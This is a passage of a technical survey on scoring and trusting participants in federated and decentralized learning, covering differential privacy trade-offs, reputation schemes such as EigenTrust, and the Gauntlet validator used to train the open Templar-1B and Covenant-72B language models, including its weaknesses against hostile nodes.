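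As a compromise, a scheme called SHARE adds up updates in small random groups and scores the group averages. Larger groups hide each node's update better but are harder to judge. If 20% of nodes are hostile, about half of all groups of three contain at least one hostile node.

### Noise blurs the scores

Differential privacy adds random noise to help protect the data from people who study the finished model, which hiding the updates doesn't do. It guarantees that changing one person's data (or one example, depending on the version) multiplies the probability of any result by at most $e^\varepsilon$, apart from a small allowance $\delta$. A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives more privacy but requires more noise.

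If nodes don't trust the server, each has to add noise to its own update, which makes honest updates harder to recognise. Suppose an honest update has 10,000 parameters and length 1, and points exactly along $g_0$. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per parameter has a total length of about 10, so the cosine with $g_0$ drops from 1 to about 0.1. An attacker can skip the noise and send an update 80 degrees away from $g_0$, which scores 0.17, higher than the honest update.

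Distances work no better. Two honest updates are now about 14 apart, which is also the distance between an honest update and a noiseless one of length 9 that points backwards. The noise affects averaging much less, because the average of 100 honest updates contains noise of length only about 1.

Touat and colleagues compared noise added by each node with noise added inside the secure computation. Their simulation used handwritten characters and 11,850 nodes, 24% of them hostile. When hostile nodes reversed their updates, accuracy stayed near 91% with the noise added inside the computation. With noise added at each node, accuracy was about 56 percentage points lower at $\varepsilon=10$, but only 3 points lower at $\varepsilon=100$, where there is much less noise.

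### The price of privacy and robustness together

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, worked out how much accuracy any method must give up. Their setting has $n$ nodes with $m$ examples each, $f$ hostile nodes, a model with $d$ parameters, and an honest-but-curious server. $G$ measures how much honest nodes differ. Apart from constants and logarithms, the worst-case error is at least

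$$\underbrace{\frac{d}{\varepsilon^2 n m^2}}_{\text{privacy}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{f}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2 m^2}}_{\text{both together}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{f}{n}\,G^2}_{\text{robustness}}$$

Doubling the data at every node cuts the privacy and joint terms to a quarter but leaves the robustness term unchanged. The joint term is $f/d$ times the privacy term, so with $f = 20$ hostile nodes and $d = 100{,}000$ parameters it is 5,000 times smaller.

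This result depends on the aggregation rule. For the median, the best known guarantee has an extra factor of $d$ in the joint cost, making the joint cost 20 times the privacy cost in this example. The rule that Allouah and colleagues used to match the lower bound selects the $n-f$ updates that are least spread out. With 20 hostile nodes among 100, there are about $5\times10^{20}$ ways to choose them.

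If the nodes trust the server with their data, the conflict largely disappears, and earlier work even found that privacy and robustness help each other. Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants*, found a middle way, called CafCor. Each pair of nodes shares a random seed, as in secure aggregation, and node $i$ sends

$$\tilde g_i = g_i + v_i + \sum_{j\ne i} v_{ij}, \qquad v_{ij}=-v_{ji}$$

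Here $v_i$ is the node's own noise and $v_{ij}$ is noise that cancels in the sum. Unlike full masks, this noise is small enough that the server can still compare updates. The server finds the direction in which the updates are most spread out, lowers the weight of the nodes that contribute most to that spread, and repeats. It then uses the weighted average with the least spread of those it has computed.

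When the server down-weights a node, the noise that node shared with others no longer cancels fully, so the error grows with the number of hostile nodes. These are the main error terms, again without constants and logarithms:

| Whom the nodes trust | Error | Relative size for $n=100$, $f=5$ |
|---|---|---|
| The server | $d/(n^2\varepsilon^2)$ | 1 |
| Each other, to keep shared seeds secret | $(f+1)\,d/(n^2\varepsilon^2)$ | 6 |
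| Nobody | $d/(n\varepsilon^2)$ | 100 |

The result in the middle row holds even if all the hostile nodes give their seeds to the server.

With 5 of 100 nodes hostile, CafCor reached 83% accuracy on MNIST and 72% on pictures of clothes, the same as plain averaging with a trusted server and no attackers. Without any trusted party, accuracy rarely exceeded 30%. If the hostile nodes shared their seeds with the server, CafCor's accuracy on MNIST fell by 8 points.

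These tests used similar data at every node and very weak privacy. On MNIST, $\varepsilon$ was 27.8, which allows the probability of a result to change by a factor of more than a trillion. The tests show that shared randomness helps a great deal at a given $\varepsilon$, but they don't show that good accuracy is possible with strong privacy.

### What the scores give away

Some scores, such as ERR and LFR, undo secure aggregation completely because they compare the aggregate with and without each node. In the masking example, the sum is 31 with C and 19 without it, so C's update is 12.

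Distances can reveal almost as much. A scheme called BREA computes the distance between every pair of updates securely, but then shows the server all the distances so that it can run Multi-Krum. In the earlier Krum example, nodes A and C are only 0.14 apart. If C tells the server its own update, the server knows A's to within 0.14. Even if no node shares its update, the distances show which nodes have similar data.

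The server can learn little about an update with 100,000 parameters from a single cosine, but it can still learn something about the node. If a hospital scores low in every round against a root dataset of common diseases, its patients are probably unusual. The individual losses in *Fast, Private, and Protected* give a similar hint, and the server needs to see them to pick the nodes with the highest losses.

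Security proofs often treat such information as permitted. The proof by Wu and colleagues includes the cosines in what the servers see, and the one in *Efficient Byzantine-Robust Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Dimension Compression* (2025) includes the aggregation weights. These proofs concern what the servers can learn beyond the scores, so they don't show that the scores are harmless.

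A server that learned only whether each node passed would get at most one bit per node per round. Franzese and colleagues' version of FLTrust reveals no scores, so nobody can build up a reputation for a node unless the committees also pass on the scores as secret shares.

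## Establishing trust when no single scorer is trusted

Most of the schemes described so far assume an honest server that can collect all the available evidence. Some networks have no server. For example, drones or sensors that train together may exchange models directly with the devices in range. Other networks have a server, but the nodes have little reason to accept its scores. In either case, each node has to decide for itself which nodes to learn from. It has first-hand evidence about only the few nodes it deals with, so it depends on reports from others to judge the rest.

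Gholami and colleagues describe this situation with two pairs of terms. Direct trust comes from a node's own dealings with another node, while indirect trust links two nodes that have never dealt with each other. Local trust is an opinion that rests only on first-hand evidence, and global trust combines it with the opinions of others. (The word "global" is slightly misleading, because two nodes can have different global trust in a third.)

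### Combining neighbours' opinions

Let $\tau_{ij}$ be node $i$'s local trust in node $j$, which Gholami and colleagues compute as a Beta reputation, and let $t_{ij}$ be its global trust. Node $i$ asks its neighbours what they think of $j$ and gives more weight to the neighbours it trusts more:

$$t_{ij} \leftarrow \sum_{l} w_{il}\, t_{lj}, \qquad w_{il} = \frac{\tau_{il}}{\sum_{k}\tau_{ik}}$$

Both sums run over $i$'s neighbours other than $j$, which excludes $j$'s opinion of itself. All nodes repeat the step several times, so opinions spread beyond immediate neighbours.

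Suppose three nodes, A, B and C, each have an opinion of a fourth, D. A trusts B at 0.9 and C at 0.3, which gives them weights of 0.75 and 0.25. B gives A a weight of 0.8 and C 0.2, and C weights A and B equally. Their first-hand opinions of D are 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8. The table shows what happens to A's and B's trust in D when C is honest, and when C instead reports 0 every time:

| | A, honest C | B, honest C | A, lying C | B, lying C |
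|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| After 1 pass | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| After 2 passes | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| After 10 passes | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

With an honest C, A's and B's opinions of D settle at about 0.76. With a lying C, they fall towards zero, even though A and B both distrust C and know from experience that D is good. The formula leaves out a node's own evidence, so A and B keep averaging each other's latest opinion with C's zero, and a liar that never changes its answer eventually determines the result, however small its weight.

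A simple fix is for each node to give its own first-hand opinion half the weight in every pass. A's trust in D then settles at 0.55 and B's at 0.67. This doesn't help a node that has never dealt with D, because that node has no first-hand opinion of D to include.

### EigenTrust and its trusted few

EigenTrust fixes the calculation to a few chosen nodes instead. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina designed it for file sharing, where hostile peers hand out fake files, and described it in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*. Each peer $i$ counts its good downloads from peer $j$, subtracts the bad ones, and replaces negative results with zero. It then divides by its total over all peers to get $c_{ij}$, the share of its trust that goes to $j$. Unlike in the previous scheme, all peers share a single score $t_j$ for peer $j$:

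$$t_j \leftarrow (1-a)\sum_i c_{ij}\,t_i + a\,p_j$$

Here $p_j$ is positive only for pre-trusted peers, and the constant $a$ sets how much trust returns to them in every pass.

In a network of four peers, A gives 90% of its trust to B and 10% to M, and B gives all of its trust to A. M and N are hostile and give all of their trust to each other. If $a=0$, trust flows from A to M and never returns, so M and N end up with all of it. With $a=0.2$ and A as the pre-trusted peer, they get 19%. If the designers had mistakenly chosen M as the pre-trusted peer instead, M and N would again get all the trust.

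Kamvar and colleagues call pre-trusted peers essential and suggest choosing very few, such as the network's designers. EigenTrust therefore still relies on trusted peers, but only for a starting point, not to run the system. This fits Cheng and Friedman's proof that no reputation formula can resist Sybils if it treats all members alike. Peers also can't compute their own scores, since they would lie. Instead, a hash function assigns several other peers to compute each score, and they settle disagreements by majority vote. A colluding group of more than 40% of the network could influence that vote.

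In a simulation where 40% of peers were hostile and colluded, about 87% of downloads were fake without EigenTrust and about 10% with it. Kamvar and colleagues attribute most of the remaining fakes to honest users' mistakes, such as passing on a fake file they had failed to delete.

### Good learners can be bad witnesses

EigenTrust assumes that trust is transitive, so if A trusts B and B trusts D, A has reason to trust D. Kamvar and colleagues argue that peers who are honest about files are probably also honest in their reports. They also tested an attack that exploits this assumption, in which one group of hostile peers, the spies, uploads only good files and uses the trust it earns to vouch for a second group that uploads only fakes. With about 500 good uploads, the attackers got 5,000 fake downloads, twice as many as when each hostile peer mixed good files with fakes. Donato, Paniccia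 and colleagues likewise found that EigenTrust performs poorly against an attack coordinated between two kinds of hostile peers.

In federated learning, a spy would train properly on good data and lie only about other nodes. Gholami and colleagues acknowledge that trust is not transitive in every application, but their formula uses $\tau_{il}$ both for how well a node trains and for how much to believe its reports about other nodes. Suppose A trusts B and C equally as learners, at 0.9 each. B reports that D deserves 0.9, and C falsely reports 0. Weighting the reports by these scores, A computes an average of 0.45 for D. If A also keeps a separate score for honesty in reporting, 0.9 for B and 0.1 for C, and uses that as the weight, the average is 0.81.

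*Flow-based reputation with uncertainty* (2014) describes this distinction formally, as one between functional trust in a node's ability to do a job and referral trust in its ability to recommend others. A chain of trust is valid only if every link is referral trust except the last, which must be functional. *Clarifying Trust in Social Internet of Things* (2017) adds that whether trust carries over depends on the task, so a good judge of image models may know nothing about language models.

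The 2014 paper also explains how subjective logic, a calculus for uncertain opinions, discounts a report. An opinion has three parts, belief $b$, disbelief $d$ and uncertainty $u$, which add up to 1. If $x$ is A's opinion of B as a witness and $y$ is B's opinion of D, A's resulting opinion of D is

$$\big(x_b y_b,\ \ x_b y_d,\ \ x_d + x_u + x_b y_u\big)$$

With $x=(0.8, 0.1, 0.1)$ and $y=(0.6, 0.3, 0.1)$, the result is $(0.48, 0.24, 0.28)$. A's doubts about B become uncertainty about D. If A fully disbelieves B, A learns nothing about D. This is better than treating a liar's accusation as weak evidence against D.

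A node still has to work out which other nodes are lying. In *A Robust Reputation System for P2P and Mobile Ad-hoc Networks*, Buchegger and Le Boudec have every node keep a reputation rating and a separate trust rating for each node it cares about. A node updates another node's trust rating according to how well that node's reports fit what it already believed. In *Analysis of a reputation system for mobile ad-hoc networks with liars*, Mundinger and Le Boudec (2005) studied a version in which nodes ignore any report too far from their own opinion. They found a sharp transition between conditions where lying has no effect and conditions where it does.

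These checks assume that honest witnesses roughly agree. *TRIP-Shapley* (2025), in which nodes report how much each neighbour contributed to training, states this assumption explicitly and replaces reports that differ too much from a reference. But honest nodes with heterogeneous data have good reason to disagree. An update from a children's hospital may help another children's hospital and harm a geriatric clinic, so their reports can differ even when both are truthful.

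Another approach is to make endorsing a node risky. *Enforcing Trust Accountability with Backward Propagation* (Wu and Konstantinidis, 2026) penalises the endorsers of a node that misbehaves, then the endorsers' endorsers, discounting the penalty by a factor $\gamma$ at each step. Suppose A endorses only B, B endorses only D, and complaints about D produce a penalty signal of 0.8. With $\gamma=0.5$, B loses 0.4 and A loses 0.2. Endorsers of good nodes earn rewards in the same way, and a newcomer starts with a reputation based on those of its endorsers.

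This would penalize the spies for their recommendations. However, the formula adds up complaints no matter who made them, so a liar could harm a node and everyone who vouched for it. The formula might also discourage members from vouching for an honest newcomer with unusual data, whose updates are likely to attract complaints.

### Training without a server

Gholami and colleagues used their opinion formula in the serverless experiment with 80 nodes. The nodes trained on radar data, and each moved its model towards its neighbours' models, weighted by global trust and the amount of data. With trust scoring, the loss was 0.18 under attack, compared with 0.14 when there was no attack.

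The attack was weak, since the eight corrupt nodes only sent random parameters. The paper also describes a harder version that draws the parameters from a range twice as wide, but plots results only for the milder one. Even the harder version is random noise, with no consistent push in any direction. The paper doesn't describe the corrupt nodes giving false opinions, so the experiment didn't test the part of the method most vulnerable to lying. It also didn't compare the method with local trust alone, so it doesn't show whether the neighbours' opinions helped.

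*Trust-Aware Topology Learning for Dynamic Decentralized Federated Learning under Adversaries* (Vaishnav, Rangwala and colleagues, 2026) includes participants that lie. Its system, DMTT, is for moving devices that tell one another which devices are connected. Each node trains a personal model and keeps three scores for every neighbour: how well the neighbour's model works on the node's own data, how honestly the neighbour reports its connections, and how reliable the link is. To be eligible, a neighbour must meet minimum standards for its model and its honesty, and its parameters must not be too large. The node then learns from at most five eligible neighbours.

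The honesty score is a Beta reputation. Each node checks whether a neighbour it exchanged a message with in this round includes it in the neighbour's list of connections. When 30 of 100 nodes were hostile, honest nodes' scores rose to about 0.99 and lying nodes' scores fell to about 0.01.

These are the accuracies on UCI HAR, a dataset for recognising activities such as walking or sitting from phone sensors. Hostile nodes lied about their connections and also sent noisy models:

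| Hostile nodes | DMTT | Krum | Each node training alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96.0% | 76.8% to 88.7% | about 92% |
| 30% | 93.6% | 76.8% to 88.7% | about 92% |
| 40% to 60% | 88.0% to 90.7% | 73.4% to 81.9% | about 92% |
| 80% | 90.8% | 92.7% | 92.7% |

(The Krum figures in the first two rows are a single range covering 10% to 30%.) Vaishnav and colleagues' figures for UCI HAR show that an honest node would have done better training alone when 40% or more of the nodes were hostile. This contradicts their claim that DMTT was the only method to beat training alone at every hostile share on both of their datasets. On the other dataset, PAMAP2, they report that cooperation was better at every share.

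The lying nodes were also easy to catch, because they left every honest node off their lists in every round and so failed every check. With one check per round and the published settings, a node that lies half the time would keep an honesty score of about 0.5, twice the required 0.25. The score's standard deviation would be about 0.15, below the 0.3 at which the penalty for uncertainty begins, so the node would avoid the penalty that Vaishnav and colleagues expect to reduce its influence. The noise was so large that the limit on parameter size alone might have removed the hostile models, so the experiment doesn't show how much the honesty score contributed.

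A node can avoid being misled by dishonest reports if it doesn't ask other nodes whom to trust. In *Learned Neighbor Trust for Collaborative Deployment in Model-Agnostic Decentralized Learning* (Lanier, Ge and colleagues, 2026), each node tests its neighbours' predictions on its own labelled examples and learns how much weight to give each neighbour. One node with seven neighbours relied mostly on two that had larger models, and reached 89.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 83.8% alone. This is purely direct trust, so a node learns nothing about nodes beyond its neighbours. The node also needs some labelled data, and it has to show its test images to its neighbours, which federated learning was meant to avoid.

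### Several scorers instead of one

*FoggyTrust* keeps a central server but hands the scoring to intermediate computers called fog nodes. Each fog node serves a group of nodes with similar data, holds a root dataset that resembles theirs, and runs FLTrust within the group. The server then combines the groups' updates without scoring them. In the main tests, 100 nodes formed ten groups of ten, and 20% of nodes were hostile. The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10, with the range covering three ways of combining the groups:

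| Attack | FLTrust | FoggyTrust |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 53.8% to 55.0% |
| Krum attack | 32.1% | 48.4% to 49.6% |
| Trimmed-mean attack | 32.6% | 46.7% to 52.3% |
| Flipped labels | 52.8% | 50.0% to 51.7% |

Local scoring helped a great deal against manipulated updates but slightly hurt against poisoned data. The paper attributes this to training on wrong labels, which produces plausible updates that agree with one another, and to the smaller group size, since a group of ten leaves less room for error than a group of 100. Arithmetic supports the second point. If 20 hostile nodes fall at random into ten groups of ten, the chance that at least one group is half hostile is more than one in five.

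Some of *FoggyTrust*'s gain over FLTrust may come from extra clean data, because ten fog nodes with 100 examples each hold ten times as much as FLTrust's server. When the fog nodes shared 100 examples between them, accuracy on MNIST without an attack fell from 96% to 79%. On wildlife photographs from three African reserves, plain averaging beat both FLTrust and *FoggyTrust*, with or without an attack. FLTrust reached 43% accuracy on those photographs under the trimmed-mean attack, and *FoggyTrust* reached 60%.

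*FoggyTrust* also doesn't reduce the need for trusted scorers. It has ten fog nodes and a server, and the server doesn't check the fog nodes, so a hostile fog node could distort the average as much as any single node can under plain averaging.

*OpenCLAW-Nexus* replaces the server's private root dataset with a public benchmark. Nodes vote on whether a model is acceptable, with votes weighted by reputation, and the votes then change the reputations. The developers ran it on 1,000 nodes across three cloud providers. Because the benchmark is public, anyone can check a score, but an attacker can also train on the benchmark. The method needs tasks with clear right answers, and nodes that gain high reputations early have more influence over other nodes' reputations.

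### Costs, stale scores and the missing unit

Sharing opinions takes bandwidth. Suppose 1,000 nodes each have ten neighbours and exchange opinions of every node with them in ten passes per round. Each node then sends about 100,000 numbers per round, as many as in one update to a 100,000-parameter model. With a million nodes, each would send about 100 million, while the update would stay the same size. Gholami and colleagues therefore suggest computing trust only when a decision requires it, unless decisions are about as frequent as new evidence.

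Participants' opinions of one another can also reveal sensitive information. If one hospital consistently rates another's updates as useful, the two probably treat similar patients. Gholami and colleagues warn that serverless designs may worsen privacy for this reason, and that competitors may refuse to answer questions about one another.

Second-hand opinions are older than first-hand ones. If nodes pass opinions to their neighbours once per round, news that a node has turned hostile takes three rounds to travel three links, and nodes further away keep trusting it in the meantime. *A Robust Reputation System for Mobile Ad-hoc Networks* lets reputations fade, partly so that a node can't suddenly exploit a good reputation it earned long ago. *Trust-Based Incentive Mechanisms in Semi-Decentralized Federated Learning Systems* (2026) similarly lowers the scores of nodes that stop taking part.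 Gholami and colleagues propose borrowing "age of information", a measure of how out of date a receiver's knowledge is. Fading a score when it is received isn't enough unless the sender also reports how old its evidence was.

There is also no agreed unit of trust. Gholami and colleagues complain that few papers quantify trust, and that most of those assume the numbers without explaining where they come from. The lack of a common unit matters more when nodes exchange scores than when one server computes them all. If one node gives good neighbours 0.6 and another gives them 0.9, a good node's global trust depends partly on which of the two scored it. Kamvar and colleagues note that EigenTrust's scores are only relative, so two peers with equal scores may both be excellent or both mediocre. The scores also do not distinguish a peer that others have never dealt with from one that has served them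 badly.

### Why nodes should trust the server

If there is a server, the nodes need reasons to trust it too. It could ignore an honest hospital's updates or lower a competitor's score, and the victim would see only the final model. In *Distributed Machine Learning and the Semblance of Trust*, Usynin, Ziller and colleagues (2021) list what participants might want to verify, including where each update came from and whether everyone processed the inputs honestly. They found no published system for distributed learning that guaranteed honest processing, although secure hardware and cryptographic proofs could do so.

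With such a proof, a server running FLTrust could show that it computed every score correctly from a particular root dataset, but not that the dataset was fair to a hospital with unusual patients. If the server published the root dataset, honest nodes could object to it, but attackers would also learn exactly what the server tests.

Usynin and colleagues also describe systems that record each node's contributions on a blockchain, a shared log that no single member can rewrite. In some of these, the members' software chooses a different node to combine the updates in each round, so that no one party always does it. Once someone recognises that an update was harmful, the log makes it possible to trace the update to its sender.

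## Gauntlet: scoring open participants in language-model training

Gauntlet scores nodes on punctuality, effect on loss, past record and signs of copying, and pays them according to their scores. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues used it to train Templar-1B, a language model with 1.2 billion parameters (*Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, 2025). Anyone could send updates without approval or identification. Gauntlet runs on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays for AI work in its own cryptocurrency, TAO.

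A participant called a validator does the scoring and announces which updates to accept. Each node then downloads those updates and applies them to its own copy of the model, so all the copies should stay identical.

The nodes trained on FineWebEdu, a public collection of web text. This makes scoring much easier than in ordinary federated learning, because the validator can test updates on the same kind of text the nodes train on and doesn't have to guess whether its root dataset resembles theirs. It can also assign text to each node and check afterwards whether the node used it. Honest updates should be fairly similar, and nodes don't need to hide them to protect private data such as patient records. The run therefore provides little evidence about how to score honest nodes with rare private data, which is the hardest problem in trust scoring.

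### How the validator scores a round

Each round ends with a short window for uploading updates. The validator runs lightweight checks on many nodes and a compute-heavy test on a few, five per round in this run.

The cheap checks establish whether an update arrived inside the window and has the right format, and whether the node's copy of the model is current. For the last of these, the node sends two parameter values from each block of the model. If $w_j$ is the validator's value and $w_j^{(i)}$ is node $i$'s, the synchronisation score over all $N$ values is

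$$\text{SyncScore}_i = \frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left|w_j - w_j^{(i)}\right|$$

Every round moves each parameter up or down by exactly the learning rate $\alpha$, so the score estimates how many rounds apart the two copies are. The threshold is 3. A node that has missed four rounds scores 4 if each sampled parameter moved in the same direction every round. If the directions were random, the moves would partly cancel and the expected score would be 1.5. The node would have to miss 15 rounds before its expected score exceeded 3.

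The compute-intensive test, $\text{LossScore}_i(D)$, is Zeno's test without the penalty for length, and it uses a random sample $D$ of the training text. The trial step is smaller than $\alpha$ because larger steps produced noisier scores and less consistent rankings.

Even so, these scores vary too much over time to compare across rounds. Suppose node A would lower the loss by 0.012 in one round and 0.003 in the next, and node B by 0.009 and 0.001. A is better both times, but if the validator tests B in the first round and A in the second, B's score is three times as high. The validator therefore ranks nodes only against others tested in the same round, and feeds the ranking into OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games. As with chess ratings, a node gains more by beating a highly rated opponent than a low-rated one. The resulting LossRating, $R_i$, serves as the node's reputation.

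Copying needs a separate test because every node can download every other node's update. A lazy node could upload somebody else's work as its own, or one person could register several nodes and send the same update from all of them. The validator therefore assigns each node its own text $D_i$ in every round and compares the update's effect on that text with its effect on random text:

$$\mu_i \leftarrow \gamma\mu_i + (1-\gamma)\,\text{sign}\big(\text{LossScore}_i(D_i) - \text{LossScore}_i(D_{rand})\big)$$

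If the update lowers the loss by 0.005 on the assigned text and 0.004 on the random text, the comparison counts as $+1$. If the two numbers are swapped, it counts as $-1$. A node that trained on its assigned text should score $+1$ on most of these comparisons, while a copier should do so on about half, which keeps the copier's $\mu_i$ near zero.

Failing any quick check multiplies $\mu_i$ by 0.75. A node's final score is $P_i = \mu_i R_i$. The updates from the 15 highest-scoring nodes are scaled to the same length and averaged with equal weight, and the other nodes contribute nothing. The nodes then keep only the sign of the averaged update for each parameter, so every parameter moves by exactly $\alpha$.

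### Two failed checks and the effect on pay

The score also determines each node's share of the payments, which is proportional to $(P_i - P_{min})^2$, where $P_{min}$ is the lowest score. Suppose a node has $\mu_i = 0.8$ and a LossRating of 30, the lowest score is 4, and the node misses the upload window twice in a row:

| | $\mu_i$ | LossRating | Final score | Payment weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
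| Before | 0.80 | 30 | 24 | 400 |
| After one failure | 0.60 | 30 | 18 | 196 |
| After two failures | 0.45 | 30 | 13.5 | 90 |

If the fifteenth-best score is 20, the node stops contributing to the model after the first failure. After the second, its payment weight is less than a quarter of what it was. The paper gives no value for $\gamma$, but if it is 0.9, the node would have to win ten comparisons in a row to get $\mu_i$ back to 0.8. With 50 nodes and five tests per round, that would take about 100 rounds.

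Squaring the scores is meant to discourage people from splitting their hardware among many nodes, which would otherwise be an easy way to create Sybils. Someone with ten GPUs earns more from one node than from ten only if the single node's score is more than $\sqrt{10}$ (about 3.2) times each small node's, with both measured from the lowest score. LossRating depends on rank, so ten times the hardware doesn't guarantee a score that much higher.

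Measuring from the lowest score also creates a loophole, at least in the published formula. If one node scores $-30$, a copier with a score of 0 gets a payment weight of $30^2 = 900$, and a good node with a score of 24 gets $54^2 = 2{,}916$. The copier should earn almost nothing, but it earns nearly a third as much as the good node. Someone with many idle nodes could exploit this by setting up one more to score as badly as possible, for instance by making the model worse on its assigned text and better on everything else.

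### The 1.2-billion-parameter run

The run lasted 20,000 rounds. According to Learn Bittensor's *τemplar*, a guide to the project, about 200 GPUs took part and each round took 84 seconds, which makes roughly 19 days of training. For comparison, Lidin and colleagues trained a model of the same size with AdamW, a standard optimiser, on 15 nodes they controlled. Each node processed 400,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per round.

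| | Templar-1B | AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 51.0% | 51.0% |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 71.4% | 71.9% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 59.2% | 58.9% |
| Training text, in tokens | 100–200 billion (estimate) | 120 billion |

Templar-1B's loss also fell faster in the first half of the run. Lidin and colleagues suggest that payment encouraged node operators to process more text than the supplied program did, or to tune their settings. The models are about equally good after the same number of rounds, but Templar-1B may have used up to two-thirds more text.

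The run was not a controlled test against attacks. It had no known number of planted hostile nodes and no parallel run without the scores, and the system's developers wrote the report. Their simulations covered one node that processed twice as much text as normal and one that had fallen three rounds behind. LossRating soon distinguished both from an ordinary node, but neither case simulated cheating.

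Lidin and colleagues also don't report how often the comparison of assigned and random text catches copiers. A node could probably pass it by combining a copied update with a little training on its assigned text, if it finished before the upload window closed.

### Covenant-72B

The developers, now called Covenant AI, next used Gauntlet to train a model 60 times as large. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes that run, which produced a 72-billion-parameter model from about 1.1 trillion tokens. Each node needed at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. In each round, the nodes trained for 20 minutes, then exchanged compressed updates for about 70 seconds.

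At least 70 different nodes contributed over the whole run, with at most 20 accepted per round. On average, 24.4 nodes submitted updates in a round and 16.9 were accepted. The limit explains only part of that difference, since 16.9 is well below 20. The checks presumably removed the others, but the report doesn't count hostile nodes separately from those that were merely slow or unlucky, so it gives no false-alarm rate.

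The validator now ran the checks that needed little computation on every node, and scaled updates relative to the median length in the round. A node whose update improved the model more on random text than on its assigned text received a negative score, though the original formula already counted such a comparison as $-1$. A new optimiser, SparseLoCo, applied the average update instead of only its signs. This removed the guarantee that no parameter could move by more than $\alpha$ in a round, so protection against oversized updates depended more on the length limit.

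The model did about as well as two models of similar size that were trained in ordinary data centres:

| | Covenant-72B | K2 (65B) | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
| ARC-Challenge | 56.8% | 53.8% | 57.4% |
| ARC-Easy | 80.9% | 76.0% | 79.6% |
| PIQA | 81.6% | 82.5% | 82.6% |
| OpenBookQA | 44.0% | 48.0% | 49.4% |
| HellaSwag | 80.6% | 82.9% | 84.3% |
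| WinoGrande | 75.9% | 76.4% | 80.4% |
| MMLU | 67.1% | 65.5% | 65.6% |

Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the models differ in data and training methods, so the table can't isolate the effect of open participation. The table does show that open participation, with this scoring, didn't ruin a large model. But the standard of comparison is old. Jack Clark writes in *ImportAI 449* (2026) that the model would have been pleasing in 2023 or 2024 but "might be a bit old fashioned in 2026".

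According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), Covenant AI's network was the largest active decentralized training network the author could find, but it had about 300 times less computing power than a leading data centre. The author expects that trust problems won't ultimately prevent such networks from growing. The author argues in detail that slow connections are a solvable problem, but offers no comparable argument about trust.

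### Attacks and the gaps in the tests

Participants did try to exploit the system. According to Learn Bittensor, somebody disrupted the whole network on Christmas Day, apparently in 2024, by sending updates with enormous values, and the developers needed 48 hours to fix the problem. Other participants copied updates, or earned a good score and then switched off their machines. The 0.75 penalty works well against switching off, because the validator runs the quick checks on the current top 15 in every round. A node that stops sending updates loses about three-quarters of its score in five rounds.

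TAO Daily's *Const and Sam Dare Discusses Covenant-72B Launch at Covenant AI’s TGIF* recounts that Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, drew the lesson "Don't fight your miners" from the early attacks (miners are Bittensor's name for nodes). Dare meant that the rewards should make useful work the most profitable strategy. This makes sense for participants who want money, but it won't stop someone who is willing to pay to damage the model.

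Because nodes compete for rewards, an honest node can score low in Gauntlet just by running the supplied program unchanged. Learn Bittensor warns that participants who do this will lose their registration because the program isn't competitive enough.

Lidin and colleagues admit that the tests may miss some malicious behaviour entirely, and that a node may send one very damaging update before its score falls.

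Rescaling every update to the same length addresses the simplest version of the second problem, the enormous update. Lidin and colleagues say this greatly reduced the effect of bad nodes in practice, though they give no figures. They also expect badly scaled updates to get poor loss scores. But when the validator tests an update, it applies only the signs, which stay the same even if the update is multiplied by a thousand.

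A subtler weakness is that the test compares signs and ignores magnitudes. Suppose a model has 1,000 parameters and 14 honest nodes agree completely. Every update has length 1, and the honest nodes spread theirs evenly, so each parameter gets about 0.032 from each node and 0.44 from all 14. A fifteenth node sends tiny values with the correct sign for 996 parameters and $-0.5$, the wrong direction, for the other four. It scores almost as well as an honest node because 99.6% of its signs are correct, yet it outweighs the other 14 on those four parameters when the updates are averaged.

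By the same arithmetic, one node in Templar-1B could reverse the updates to about 6 million of the 1.2 billion parameters, ignoring the effects of compression. Each parameter would still move by only $\alpha$ per round, so the attacker would have to repeat the attack over many rounds. Nobody has published a test of whether this could do serious harm.

The validator fully tests only a sample of nodes each round, which gives an attacker time. If 50 nodes take part and the validator picks five at random each round, a node has a 35% chance of going ten rounds without a full test. It keeps its LossRating during that time, and one bad ranking may not be enough to remove it from the top 15. A full test could also miss a planted error, like any test based on average loss.

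The hardware requirement probably offers more protection against Sybils than the formula does. Galaxy Research, part of a company that invests in cryptocurrency, puts the price of a B200 at more than $30,000, so the eight needed for one Covenant-72B node would cost at least $240,000 to buy. An attacker could rent them for much less, but would still need enough computing power to outcompete honest nodes. The hardware requirement also excludes nearly everyone else, although the system is formally open to all.

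### Validators with money at stake

Nodes also need a reason to trust the validators. Bittensor requires each validator to put up a stake, cryptocurrency it can lose for dishonest or faulty behaviour. Several validators score the nodes, and the network combines their results. The stake discourages cheating only if somebody can detect it, for instance by repeating the tests. The stake also doesn't correct a flawed test, since honest validators running the same formula will make the same mistake.

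In the 2025 system, the validator with the largest stake alone supplied the list of the top 15 nodes and the saved copies of the model that late arrivals needed, which gave it much the same power as a central server. Lidin and colleagues described this as a simplification that later versions could remove. According to Covenant AI's progress report *Checkpoint-One*, the main validator sometimes ran out of memory during the 72-billion-parameter run, which could put honest nodes out of sync with the model.

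Validators also have financial interests. Galaxy Research reports that 41% of the rewards in each of Bittensor's projects go to nodes, 41% to validators and their backers, and 18% to the project's owner. A validator that secretly ran some of the nodes could profit by scoring them generously. Galaxy Research lists collusion, Sybils and keeping validators honest among the network's continuing problems.

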